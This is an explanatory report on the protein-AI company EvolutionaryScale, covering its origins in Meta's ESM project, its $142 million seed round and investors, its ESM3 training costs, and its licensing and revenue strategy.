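# EvolutionaryScale: its founding in 2023, its $142 million seed round and its commercial strategy

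## Who founded EvolutionaryScale, and why did they leave Meta?

EvolutionaryScale was an artificial intelligence company, with offices in New York and San Francisco, that built models of proteins for biologists and drug makers. Researchers who had worked together at Meta, Facebook's owner, founded it in July 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public benefit named in its charter alongside shareholders' returns. In June 2024 the company announced a seed round (a start-up's first substantial sale of shares to investors) of more than $142 million. In November 2025 its team moved to Biohub, the non-profit research organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan.

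The company grew out of Evolutionary Scale Modeling (ESM), a series of models that its founders began developing at Meta in 2019.

### How a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Biologists write each of the 20 standard kinds as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of text. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does, such as sensing light in the eye, fighting an infection or breaking down plastic. There are 20²⁰⁰ possible strings for a chain of only 200 amino acids, which, as Meta AI's *ESM Metagenomic Atlas* (2022) points out, is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

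A protein language model learns from these strings roughly as a text model learns from sentences, by filling in blanks. Meta illustrated this with the fragment GL_KKE_AHY_G, in which three letters are missing. Before training, the model gives each of the 20 amino acids a 5% probability of filling the first blank. If the missing letter is S, for serine, the training program measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to S, here −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. It then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce this error, and moves on to another blank in another protein. After millions or billions of sequences, the model might give S a probability of 60% in that position, for an error of about 0.5.

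This exercise teaches a model some biology because of how proteins evolve. Two amino acids that are far apart in the string may touch in the folded protein. If one carries a positive charge and the other a negative charge, they attract each other, and a mutation in one may do less damage when a matching mutation occurs in the other. Over evolutionary time, the two positions tend to change together. A model can predict one more accurately by using the other, and learning to do this gives it a clue about which parts of the chain lie close together in space. Meta's researchers found information about folded structure in the internal states of a model trained only on sequences.

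This matters because gene sequencing has filled public databases with billions of protein sequences, but far fewer structures are known, and working out just one by X-ray crystallography can take weeks to years. The models also improved as they grew, and larger models cost more to train. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run.

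### ESM at Meta, 2019 to 2022

Alexander Rives started ESM at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, while he was a graduate student at New York University, according to RAISE Summit's speaker biography *Alex Rives*. He was still a student when the project's best-known result appeared; NYU's *Alexander Rives' work on using AI technology to predict protein structure* describes him as a doctoral student working with Yann LeCun and Rob Fergus.

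The first model, ESM1, came out in 2019. The review *Generative models for protein sequence modeling* reports that it was trained on 250 million protein sequences. EvolutionaryScale's June 2024 launch statement, which Amazon (2024) carries on its press site, describes ESM1 as "widely considered to be the first transformer language model for proteins". A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and similar systems. Rives's biographies use much the same phrase, so it should probably count as the founders' own claim rather than as several independent judgements.

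ESM1b followed in 2020, and scientists used it to predict how the COVID-19 virus might evolve and to look for genetic causes of disease. Salvatore Candido, who later co-founded EvolutionaryScale, recalled in an interview with Benchling's *Behind the Model* that these early models could suggest changes to existing proteins and roughly predict how a protein folds. ESM2 applied far more computation to the same idea. Meta trained versions from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, and the larger models' internal states captured protein structure in more detail, eventually enough to predict the positions of individual atoms.

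ESMFold, the program that made those predictions, added a second network to ESM2 to turn the language model's internal states into three-dimensional coordinates. It had to match AlphaFold, the program with which Google's DeepMind had transformed the field in 2020. AlphaFold first searches large databases for a protein's evolutionary relatives, then identifies the paired changes among them. ESMFold skips the search because the language model already learned such patterns during training. Meta said this made ESMFold up to 60 times faster.

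In November 2022 Meta used that speed to publish the ESM Metagenomic Atlas, a free database of more than 600 million predicted protein structures. Researchers find metagenomic proteins by sequencing genetic material straight from soil, seawater or the human gut, often without knowing which organism it came from. Predicting all the structures took two weeks on about 2,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, or around four seconds of one processor's time per protein.

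ESMFold's speed came with some loss of accuracy. Hýsková, Maršálková and Šimeček (2026), in *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding*, compared it with AlphaFold2 on 1,337 protein chains whose structures were deposited between July 2022 and July 2024, too late for either program to have trained on them. The median error in the position of the chain's backbone was 1.30 ångströms for AlphaFold2 and 1.74 for ESMFold (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). By the researchers' criteria, 8.9% of AlphaFold2's predictions were poor, compared with 13.0% of ESMFold's. They judged the difference in quality negligible for many proteins. They put the speed advantage of programs that skip the database search at 10 to 30 times, well below Meta's best case.

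The comparison also found that ESMFold had smaller errors on artificial proteins, which have no natural relatives to look up, than on natural ones, while AlphaFold2 did worse on artificial proteins by one of the measures. This bears on what the ESM team did next because it is encouraging for anyone who wants to design proteins, though it doesn't show that ESMFold handled all unfamiliar proteins well. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, said in Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* that his team had found the first version of ESMFold not especially good at unusual proteins.

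Other scientists quickly adopted the models. EvolutionaryScale's launch essay, *ESM3*, lists several outside uses. In one, the drug company BioNTech and the AI firm InstaDeep adapted an ESM model to the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. By the end of 2022, the group had a well-known series of models with users in industry, but it was still part of Meta, whose business was selling advertising.

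### Why the team left Meta, and when

Meta disbanded the group in the spring of 2023. The Financial Times broke the news that August, in a story reposted by Today in the Markets as *Meta disbands protein-folding team in shift towards commercial AI*. Three people familiar with the restructuring told the newspaper that about a dozen scientists had worked on ESMFold and that the group was cut in the lay-offs of Meta's "year of efficiency", as Zuckerberg called it, which eliminated about 20,000 jobs. Investors were calling for profit and growth. Meta had also fallen behind OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which all had chatbots on the market, and in February 2023 it had set up a generative AI team under its product chief, Chris Cox. By August that team had several hundred members, some from FAIR.

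The salaries of a dozen people can't have mattered much to a company with thousands of AI scientists and engineers. The newspaper's sources saw the closure as a sign that Meta wanted research that would earn money. Yaniv Shmueli, a former Meta AI engineering manager who had worked on ESMFold, said on the record that Meta now wanted research to help it as a business, "rather than just some curiosity projects". Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, replied that the company remained committed to exploratory research at FAIR. Both statements can be true, since Meta kept FAIR open when it ended this project.

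Academics worried about the free services the team left behind, and Meta would not confirm that it would maintain the one that ran ESM on new sequences. At least part of it stayed available long after the team left, since Hýsková and colleagues got their ESMFold predictions through the atlas's online service, and their test set includes structures from as late as July 2024.

Rives was not terribly surprised by Meta's decision, according to Goldman (2024), *Meta axed his AI biology research team*. "Meta is not a biotechnology company," he told Sharon Goldman, a Fortune reporter, when EvolutionaryScale launched. He called Meta an "incredible" place to have done the work because of its open research culture, but said that the team had wanted to take the models to "the next level of scaling" and that a new company was the right place for it. ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's first model, used roughly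 25 times as much computation as ESM2, according to NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design*.

It is unclear whether the founders chose to leave Meta or were laid off. The launch statement says only that the founding team "left" Meta and does not mention the disbanding. The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead*, which summarizes the Financial Times story, says Meta laid off the whole team. The original story is less specific and does not give the terms on which any individual left. Most likely, Meta's decision forced the timing of their departure, and the wish for more computing power shaped what the researchers did afterwards. Rives had some reason to describe the departure as a choice, because he was speaking more than a year later and had a new company to present.

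Accounts of the timing also conflict, mostly because the news came several months after the event. According to the launch statement, the founding team left Meta in April 2023 and the company was founded in July. The Financial Times's "this spring" fits that, and a report that Forbes published in August 2023 appears to as well. *Former Meta researchers established AI biotech startup EvolutionaryScale, securing $40 million funding*, a rewrite of the Forbes report, dates the Meta unit's closure to April.

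Some writers mistook the date of the news for the date Meta disbanded the team. On 12 August 2023, the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023) said that Meta had disbanded it "earlier this week", just above a quotation from the Financial Times. Goldman's article, published ten months later, probably repeats the mistake, since it dates the disbanding to August 2023 and says Rives started the company immediately afterwards. That order can't be right if the company already existed in July. Forbes reported that the company was seeking seed money by June, slightly before its official founding, but founders often approach investors before the paperwork is done.

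### The founders and who ran the company

According to the same Forbes account, eight people founded the company, all from the Meta unit, but it names only Rives. The launch statement doesn't list the founders either. Later documents identify two more, Tom Sercu and Salvatore Candido. Of the eight, only Rives, Sercu and Candido have roles on record.

Rives studied philosophy and biology at Yale before earning his doctorate in computer science at New York University. According to his RAISE Summit biography, he co-founded several biotechnology companies before EvolutionaryScale, including Fate Therapeutics, Syros Pharmaceuticals and Kallyope. At Meta, he led ESM from its beginning.

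Sercu had co-led the protein team at FAIR in New York and worked on every stage from ESM1 to the atlas, according to his Biohub staff page, *Tom Sercu*. Before working on proteins, he had worked on speech recognition at New York University and IBM, and on the theory of generative models. At EvolutionaryScale he was vice-president of engineering, led hiring and set up much of the company's operations.

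Candido became chief technology officer. Biohub's *Salvatore Candido* describes him as a former co-lead of the "AI for math and science" part of FAIR, so his responsibilities at Meta extended beyond proteins. Before that, he worked on Google's search algorithm and was chief technology officer of Project Loon, Google's high-altitude balloon venture, where he led the technical work on the balloons' steering algorithms.

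Sources differ on Rives's title. The caption to his photograph in Fortune calls him "founder and CEO", but the launch statement of the same day calls him co-founder and chief scientist, as does TechCrunch's report of the launch, available as Creative Collaboration's *EvolutionaryScale, backed by Amazon and Nvidia, raises $142M for protein-generating AI* (2024). His later institutional biographies also give his title as chief scientist, so the caption is probably a mistake. The mistake would be understandable, since neither the launch statement nor the TechCrunch report names a chief executive, and pharmaphorum's *EvolutionaryScale emerges with $142m for AI drug discovery* says only that Rives led the company. In practice, he seems to have been its head, with Sercu handling much of the day-to-day organisation.

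By February 2025, Rives also held two academic posts while still chief scientist at EvolutionaryScale. Broad Institute's *Alex Rives* (2025) lists him as a core member of the institute, a biomedical research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, and as an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT. He kept both affiliations when he later became a head of science under Zuckerberg and Chan, according to Biohub's *Alex Rives*.

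EvolutionaryScale grew from eight former Meta researchers in 2023 to roughly 20 employees by June 2024, when it announced its seed round. The round came to about $7 million per employee, far more than the company could need for salaries. Rives told Goldman that the round was so large because models of this kind "require a great deal of compute to build and train".

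## How was the $142 million raised, and what was it meant to pay for?

In August 2023, within weeks of EvolutionaryScale's founding, Forbes reported that Lux Capital, a New York venture capital firm, had led an investment of at least $40 million that valued the company at about $200 million. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, technology investors who work as a pair, also took part. The company first announced its funding on 25 June 2024, when it said it had raised "more than $142 million" and unveiled ESM3, which generates proteins from prompts about their sequence, structure and function. Friedman, Gross and Lux led the round, and Amazon, NVIDIA's venture capital arm and some angel investors (individuals investing their own money) joined it.

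### Does the $142 million include the $40 million?

The $142 million probably includes the $40 million. The launch statement on Amazon's press site gives "more than $142 million in seed funding" as all the money EvolutionaryScale had raised. Start-ups like to advertise the largest total they can defend, and if the $40 million had been separate, the company could have claimed $182 million. *AI Biology Startup EvolutionaryScale Announces $142M Seed Financing* (2024), from the company's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, also describes a single $142 million financing. Lux Capital's website dates its investment to 2023, which fits a round that opened that year and closed in 2024. This is weaker evidence, because Lux gives only one year for each company and may simply list the first time it bought shares.

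Premier Alternatives' *EvolutionaryScale*, an entry in a database of private companies, lists the higher total of $182 million. This is the sum of the two reported figures, but the entry has no funding history to show where the extra $40 million came from. Most likely someone counted the 2023 money twice. TrueUp, another company database, lists a total of $142 million.

A regulatory filing could show whether the larger figure includes the smaller. American companies that sell shares privately usually send the Securities and Exchange Commission a short notice, Form D, with the amount sold and the date of the first sale. None of these accounts cites one for EvolutionaryScale. If the larger figure does include the smaller, investors added about $100 million between August 2023 and June 2024.

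### What was the company worth?

Neither the company nor its investors disclosed a valuation in June 2024. Databases give conflicting figures of $1.0 billion (Premier Alternatives) and $0.2 billion (TrueUp).

TrueUp's number looks like the 2023 valuation carried forward. It makes little sense as the valuation for the completed round, since investors who put $142 million into a company worth $200 million would own 71% of it, and founders rarely give up that much in a seed round. The $1.0 billion figure is plausible, because investors would have received about 14% if all the money had gone in at that valuation. But Premier Alternatives gives no source for it, so the only valuation based on reporting is the $200 million from 2023.

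The $142 million was a lot of money for a young company in AI biology, nearly three times what either Latent Labs or Radical Numerics reportedly raised. Latent Labs, a protein design company whose founder, Simon Kohl, had co-led DeepMind's protein design team, had raised $50 million in total when it began operating publicly (Tech.eu, *AI pioneer Dr Simon Kohl's Latent Labs emerges from stealth*, 2025). In June 2026, Axios (2026) reported a $50 million seed round for Radical Numerics, an AI laboratory for biological data whose founders had worked on AI-generated DNA (Lazarus, *The researchers who built AI-generated DNA just raised $50 million*, 2026).

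Lila Sciences, a Massachusetts company, announced a larger seed round of $200 million in March 2025, then another $235 million that September at a valuation of about $1.23 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025). But Lila is also building laboratories to test the ideas its models generate, while EvolutionaryScale planned to spend mostly on computing. Next to Lila's valuation, $1.0 billion looks generous for EvolutionaryScale, which had raised a third as much money.

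### Who invested, and why?

Friedman is a former chief executive of GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and Gross had worked on machine learning at Apple. Friedman told Goldman that Rives and the other Meta alumni were a "dream team" who had invented protein language modelling and had the capacity to keep scaling it up. He also liked Rives's ambition to build a model that "captures all the complexity of biology", and said he had been looking for someone who had both that ambition and the expertise to achieve it. Friedman was betting on the team and on bigger models being better, and none of the reasons he gave Goldman concerned customers or revenue.

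Josh Wolfe, Lux's co-founder, called ESM3 a "ChatGPT moment for biology" and said the company had developed the first large language model for creating novel proteins, as Tong and Hu reported in *EvolutionaryScale lands $142 million to advance AI in biology* (2024). The claim to be first is wrong. The company's own paper on ESM3, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024), cites earlier language models that generate proteins, including one whose developers had published functional proteins in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2023. ESM3 was new in its scale and in handling sequence, structure and function together.

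Lux may already have known Rives. It says it was a founder in 2015 of Kallyope, one of the biotechnology companies that Rives is said to have co-founded, though its website names four other people under Kallyope and not Rives. Lux had also invested in both of the fields that EvolutionaryScale was trying to join, through the drug discovery company Recursion and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

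Amazon and NVIDIA had a further reason to invest, because they sell products and services that companies like EvolutionaryScale and their customers need. Amazon rents out computers through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), so a drug company that adapted ESM3 to its own data on AWS would pay Amazon. Nine of the ten largest drug companies already used AWS's AI and health services. MobiHealthNews' *AWS partners with EvolutionaryScale following its $142M raise* included a statement from Matt Wood, then AWS's vice-president for AI products, who praised ESM3 and said it could generate proteins that had never existed in nature.

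NVIDIA makes the H100 graphics processors (GPUs) that EvolutionaryScale used to train ESM3. It also planned to offer the model to selected customers with its paid enterprise software, according to NVIDIA's launch article. As suppliers, NVIDIA and Amazon could therefore profit from ESM3 even if their shares in EvolutionaryScale became worthless, and EvolutionaryScale might spend some of their investment on their products. It isn't known how much either company invested, or whether Amazon's contribution included credit for its cloud services, which is a common arrangement.

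### The Andromeda cluster

Friedman and Gross could offer something that many start-ups found harder to get than money. The market price of renting GPUs for short periods rose three- to fourfold between late 2020 and mid-2023, according to a16z's *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile*. Cloud companies preferred large customers with long contracts. To get the hourly price that had recently come with a six-month contract, a start-up now had to sign for three years, which could mean committing more money than it had raised. (a16z, a venture capital firm, has an interest in this story, since it planned a GPU cluster for its own start-ups.)

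Friedman and Gross set up Andromeda, a large group of linked GPUs, for the companies they had invested in. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on it, according to NVIDIA, and Hayes and colleagues thank the Andromeda team for help with computing. The project began as a single cluster of several thousand GPUs, according to Andromeda's *A view from billions of GPU-Hours*. Friedman and Gross's firm, NFDG, committed more than $100 million upfront and had more than 4,000 GPUs by early 2024, according to Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs*, which cites Forbes for the $100 million figure.

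Friedman and Gross controlled Andromeda but did not own all this hardware. Andromeda leased capacity from CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and many other suppliers, then charged start-ups a small margin. *Andromeda*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, also describes purchases of capacity from other clouds, but as a later development. It is unclear who owned the chips in the original cluster. Friedman and Gross joined Meta in 2025, and Andromeda is now a separate company valued at $1.5 billion.

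SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* names Andromeda as an example of a cluster run by venture investors, and says that such clusters rent start-ups 512 or about 1,000 GPUs for short periods at well below the usual price, in exchange for equity. That seems to conflict with Upstarts Media's report that Andromeda made a small profit on each rental. Both could be right if Andromeda bought in bulk at a discount, or if its terms varied between start-ups.

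EvolutionaryScale's own terms are not public. If it paid less than the market price, its $142 million bought more than it would have elsewhere. Whatever it paid went to a business that two of its lead investors controlled. Patrick Hsu, a biologist at the Arc Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, also linked the investors to the research. He was a co-author of the ESM3 paper, an observer on EvolutionaryScale's board and an adviser to NFDG. Hsu disclosed these roles in the paper, and such ties are common in biotechnology.

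### The three-year budget

Forbes also reported the spending plan from the founders' 2023 pitch document for investors. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported figures by subtraction and division.

| Year | Total budget | Computing | Everything else | Computing as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 million | $16 million | $22 million | 42% |
| 2 | $161 million | $100 million | $61 million | 62% |
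| 3 | $278 million | $200 million | $78 million | 72% |
| All three | $477 million | $316 million | $161 million | 66% |

The founders planned to spend two-thirds of the money on computing to train ever larger models, with that share rising each year. Between the first year and the third, spending on computing would grow more than twelvefold, while spending on everything else, including staff, laboratory work and data, would grow about three and a half times.

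The first reported investment, of at least $40 million, was almost exactly enough for year one of the three-year plan. The full $142 million covered about 30% of the plan, or all of year one and nearly eight months of year two. If year one began when the company was founded, in July 2023, spending at the planned rate would have used up the money around the beginning of March 2025. EvolutionaryScale was still operating that November, by which point the plan called for about $290 million of spending. Unless it had substantial undisclosed income or investment, it must have spent no more than about half that amount.

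The company fell short of the plans in its pitch document, which is not surprising, since a pitch describes what founders hope to do if investors give them enough money. The company was much vaguer in public in June 2024. In its launch statement, it said only that the funding would expand its models' capabilities. Rives told Tong and Hu that the money would pay for the next generation of models and for a team to work with the biotech industry.

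### What did ESM3 cost to train?

The final ESM3 training run probably cost a few million dollars, a small part of the round. Hayes and colleagues report that the largest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose that each H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its advertised peak, which is a reasonable speed for a well-run job of this size. Then:

(1.07 × 10²⁴) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 740,000 GPU-hours

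A cluster of 1,000 GPUs could do this in about a month. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost $1.5 million to $2.2 million.

This estimate assumes both the chips' speed and their price. The price could be far off, since H100 rates reached $8 an hour or more during the shortage, according to Activant Capital. At $8, the run would have cost about $6 million. If the chips had also worked at only half the assumed speed, it would have cost about $12 million. A discount from Andromeda would have lowered the cost.

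The estimate also covers only the final run of the largest model. It leaves out the smaller versions, the experiments used to choose a design, any failed runs, and the further training that taught the models to follow prompts better. It also excludes salaries, data preparation, and making and testing proteins in the laboratory. Development can easily use several times as much computing as the final run, so $16 million for the first year's computing was not obviously excessive. But ESM3 alone can't explain why the company wanted $142 million, let alone $477 million, because most of that money was for its successors.

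The scientific case for building larger models rested partly on an experiment in the ESM3 paper. Hayes and colleagues trained the model at three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and tested each on 46 design problems. In each problem, the model received the positions of a few amino acids that together bind another molecule, and had 128 attempts to design a whole protein that would hold them in place. The smallest model solved 9.5% of the problems, the middle one 19.0% and the largest 26.8%. After extra training on pairs of better and worse designs, the scores rose to 18.8%, 37.4% and 65.5%, so the largest model gained the most.

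Those numbers are encouraging for an investor deciding whether to pay for a bigger model. But they come from a computer test in which ESMFold predicted whether each design would fold correctly, and nobody made these proteins in a laboratory. The company's best-known laboratory result, a new green fluorescent protein related to the one that makes jellyfish glow, is less clear evidence for building bigger models. The researchers designed it with the 7-billion-parameter model and didn't need the largest model, which accounted for the 10²⁴ FLOP.

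On the same assumptions, another 25-fold increase in computation, like the one from ESM2 to ESM3, would have raised the cost of the final training run to roughly $37 million to $56 million. The seed round could have covered that, at least before counting the experiments leading up to the run. A second 25-fold increase would have raised the cost to roughly $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion. Cheaper chips and better methods would have reduced these costs, but to keep growing at that rate the company would have needed either much larger investors or many paying customers.

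## What was the company's mission, and how did it plan to make money?

EvolutionaryScale said its mission was to develop artificial intelligence "to understand biology for the benefit of human health and ...". It promised to do this in partnership with scientists and through "open, safe, and responsible research".

In its launch essay, EvolutionaryScale also said it wanted to make biology "programmable". Biology is already programmable in one sense, because ribosomes, the machines that make proteins in every cell, join amino acids in the order specified by RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. Biologists can write RNA instructions themselves, but seldom know which ones will produce a protein that does a particular job. The company hoped that a large enough model would learn this from evolution. A scientist could then ask for a function and receive a sequence, and simulation would replace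 much of the laboratory trial and error.

As part of this mission, the company published a responsible development framework, in which it promised to explain the benefits and risks of its research and to assess its models for risks before releasing them publicly. It also promised to put safeguards in place and to keep people in government, policy and civil society informed.

### What public benefit status required

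It isn't clear in which state EvolutionaryScale was incorporated. New York law governs its licences, but that doesn't show where the company was incorporated. Delaware is most likely, since most American start-ups with venture capital incorporate there. If so, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out its directors' duties.

Under that law, directors must balance the public benefit and shareholders' returns with the interests of anyone else the company's conduct materially affects. The law gives almost no guidance on how to balance them. Directors meet their duty if a decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, so a biologist who thought that EvolutionaryScale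 shared too little of its work would have had no claim. The company would also have had to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws required publication.

The directors could probably have lawfully given away every model or charged for all of them, so the licences are a better guide to how the company understood its mission.

### ESM3 as a product

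All three sizes of ESM3 could take any mixture of partial sequence, structure and function and fill in the rest. To demonstrate the model publicly, the company used it to design a new green fluorescent protein, a type of protein that biologists use to make parts of living cells visible. The researchers prompted ESM3 with the structure of a few amino acids from the core of a natural one, then made 96 of its designs in the laboratory. One design glowed despite being unlike any known protein, but it was 50 times dimmer than natural ones and took a week to develop its glow. A second batch of 96, starting from that design, produced esmGFP, which was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins. Its sequence is 58% identical to that of its nearest known relative. Based on the differences between natural fluorescent proteins, the company estimated that evolution would have needed more than 500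 million years to produce a difference this large.

The protein was good publicity, but the company expected customers to pay for drug design first. In Tech Brew's *A new AI startup from ex-Meta researchers is creating proteins*, Rives called this the most viable commercial use of synthetic proteins for now. He hoped to move on later to proteins that break down plastic, capture carbon or improve agriculture.

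### The revenue plan

The company told TechCrunch, whose report Creative Collaboration reposted, that it would earn money from partnerships, usage fees and revenue sharing. SiliconANGLE's *EvolutionaryScale raises $142M in seed funding to accelerate AI-powered protein discovery* (2024) gives the same list, but with licensing fees instead of usage fees.

Usage fees were the simplest source of income and could start at once. Customers would pay to send prompts to a model on a hosted service. In a partnership, EvolutionaryScale would help a drug company build ESM3 into its research, perhaps after adapting the model to that company's data. EvolutionaryScale also said it was developing specialised versions of ESM3 for drug design.

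Under revenue sharing, EvolutionaryScale would receive part of the income when researchers turned a discovery made with ESM3 into a commercial product. This could have become its largest source of revenue, because a successful drug can earn billions of dollars, but it was also the slowest. According to the TechCrunch report, the founders repeatedly warned in their pitch document, which included a three-year budget, that generative models might take a decade to help design therapies.

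Drug companies also needed persuading. Rives said in Axios' *Ex-Meta experts at AI-biotech startup offer tool to create new molecules*, "Historically, computation has not had the impact that has been promised." He thought the industry's scepticism about AI was justified because earlier tools had failed to change the basic economics of drug development. He expected the new models to do so, but a customer could only find out by paying for years of laboratory work and clinical trials.

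### Who could use which model

When ESM3 launched in June 2024, most people could get only the smallest version, which had 1.4 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale released that version's weights (the trained parameters) for non-commercial use. It offered the larger versions in a closed trial through Forge, its hosted service, and said it would favour projects that could advance science or benefit the world.

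SiliconANGLE reported that the 98-billion-parameter model on Forge was for commercial use, but TechCrunch reported that it was for non-commercial use. Rives told Axios that the interface was for non-commercial use, which supports TechCrunch's account. SiliconANGLE may have been describing the next step, since Forge later served both commercial and non-commercial users.

Companies were also supposed to get ESM3 through the two corporate investors, Amazon and NVIDIA. Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale Launches with ESM3* (2024) lists three Amazon services that would carry it, including SageMaker, which customers use to build and run AI models. Besides its paid offering for selected customers, NVIDIA planned to put the small open version on BioNeMo, its drug discovery platform.

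In December 2024 the company added a second family of models, ESM Cambrian (ESMC). These models turn a protein's sequence into numbers that capture some of its biology, but they don't generate proteins. Scientists can use the numbers to predict, for example, which mutations might make an antibody more stable. The three sizes have 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters, and each came with different terms.

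In January 2025, when the journal *Science* published the ESM3 paper, EvolutionaryScale opened Forge to the public and offered academic and industrial scientists a limited-time free preview of some of its models. The table shows the later arrangements, according to EvolutionaryScale's *Terms of Use* (2025), the commercial licence and the licences for the downloadable models.

| Model | Non-commercial users | Companies |
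|---|---|---|
| ESM3, small open version | Free download | No use of the download |
| ESM3 on Forge | Free | Free trial, then a paid licence |
| ESMC 300M | Free download, or free on Forge | Free download with labelling rules; also on Forge and SageMaker |
| ESMC 600M | Free download, or free on Forge | Forge (free trial, then paid) or SageMaker |
| ESMC 6B | Free on Forge | SageMaker |

The standard commercial licence covered ESM3 only on Forge and the 6-billion-parameter ESMC only on SageMaker, so a company that wanted both had to use two services. Despite the June 2024 announcement, the licence did not cover ESM3 on SageMaker, though selected Amazon customers may have had separate contracts.

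The terms for ESMC show which models the company thought it could charge for. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, the 300-million-parameter model performs about as well as the 650-million-parameter version of ESM2, which Meta had already released for free, so companies were unlikely to pay much for it. EvolutionaryScale did not release the weights of the 6-billion-parameter model, which clearly outperformed every version of ESM2.

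### What the licences allowed

The first licence for the open ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement*, allowed only non-commercial organisations to use the model and barred them from using it at any stage of drug discovery or development. The ban included the early work of identifying a biological target, which is a large part of what academic biomedical laboratories do. By January 2025 the company had replaced this licence. The summary of the new licence in EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* still rules out commercial activity but doesn't list the ban on drug discovery, though the full text may still include it.

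Companies could use the smallest ESMC model commercially under EvolutionaryScale's *Cambrian Open License Agreement*, but anyone who distributed the model or its outputs had to follow unusual labelling rules. Websites and products that included the model had to display the words "Built with ESM". Any drug or drug candidate found or improved with it had to carry the label "Generated with ESM", even in public filings with the US Food and Drug Administration. These rules would have given EvolutionaryScale free advertising and some record of which drugs its models had helped create. A drug company might have preferred to pay to keep its methods private.

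Paying customers agreed to EvolutionaryScale's *Inference Clickthrough License Agreement*. They could use the models to discover drugs and engineer proteins, and they owned everything the models produced for them. They could not use the models on behalf of a third party, which would rule out a contract research firm designing proteins for its clients. They also could not use the outputs to develop competing models or improve any other general model of biology.

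The licence forbids customers to "reproduce, distribute, license or resell" copies of the outputs, which is hard to reconcile with the customers' ownership of them. If the output is the amino acid sequence of an antibody, a company that licenses the antibody to a partner is arguably licensing a copy of the output. The ban probably wasn't meant to cover this, because the same agreement permits drug development, and its example of a forbidden use is building the outputs into a commercial software service. But the ban applies "notwithstanding anything to the contrary" in the agreement, so a careful lawyer would have asked for a written exception.

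Under the standard licence, customers also paid only for access and owed no royalty if they found a valuable drug. The licence therefore covered only usage fees, one of the three planned sources of income. EvolutionaryScale would have had to negotiate partnerships and revenue sharing separately with each customer.

People who used Forge for free had weaker rights. They kept ownership of their inputs but gave the company a permanent licence to use them commercially. The company could also train its own models on both inputs and outputs. The free terms have no clause giving users ownership of the outputs. One clause, which must contain a drafting mistake, forbids users to exploit outputs "for any Non-Commercial Purpose", the only kind of purpose the terms otherwise allow.

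### A university laboratory with a promising antibody

Suppose a university laboratory used Forge for free in 2025 to design an antibody that bound tightly to a protein on cancer cells. The laboratory could study the antibody and publish the results, as long as it credited EvolutionaryScale and disclosed that it had used the company's service.

The university would normally file a patent and then look for a drug company to license it. Under the free terms, filing the patent would count as commercial use, because the terms exclude patenting or licensing outputs "in connection with drug development". Changing a few amino acids wouldn't help, because the same rule also covers sequences derived from an output. So the university would need a commercial agreement before it filed, possibly years before the antibody earned any money.

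EvolutionaryScale would have had a strong bargaining position in that negotiation. Its published terms set no price for such an agreement, and the university would already have spent money on testing the antibody. The company also stored all Forge inputs and outputs, so it could have checked a sequence in a patent against its records. The standard commercial licence might not have been enough for the university either, because of the ban on licensing copies of outputs. Here the company could have asked for a share of future revenue, as it had told TechCrunch it might.

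If a drug company had funded the research, it would have counted as commercial from the start. If the laboratory had used the downloadable ESM3 under the 2024 licence, the search for a therapeutic antibody would itself have broken the rules. With the smallest ESMC model, the university could have patented and licensed the antibody if it followed the labelling rules, but the model could only have helped the scientists choose among candidates obtained some other way.

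### How rivals planned to earn money

Goldman compared EvolutionaryScale's plan with Google DeepMind's. Researchers could use a version of AlphaFold for free, while a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, worked with drug makers. Both plans combined free access for academics with income from the pharmaceutical industry, but Isomorphic applied its models to its partners' drug projects, while EvolutionaryScale mostly offered customers a tool to use themselves.

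Selling a tool suited a company of about 20 people because it could serve many customers without hiring chemists and biologists for each project. But customers kept the value of whatever they discovered unless they had agreed to share it. Isomorphic was also ahead commercially, since it already had contracts with large drug companies in June 2024. It belonged to the same group as Google, whose other businesses could pay for research released for free. EvolutionaryScale had to fund its free models with investors' money until it had enough customers.

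EvolutionaryScale gave away small models and charged companies to use the larger ones. Profluent, a San Francisco start-up that also designs proteins with language models, instead released an AI-designed gene editor, OpenCRISPR-1, for others to use for free in April 2024, but kept the AI technology behind it private.

### Open science and paid access

EvolutionaryScale defended openness, saying that sharing research and code speeds up scientific progress and helps people understand and reduce the risks. Outside scientists can examine an open model, test its limits and build on it, as they did with Meta's ESM models.

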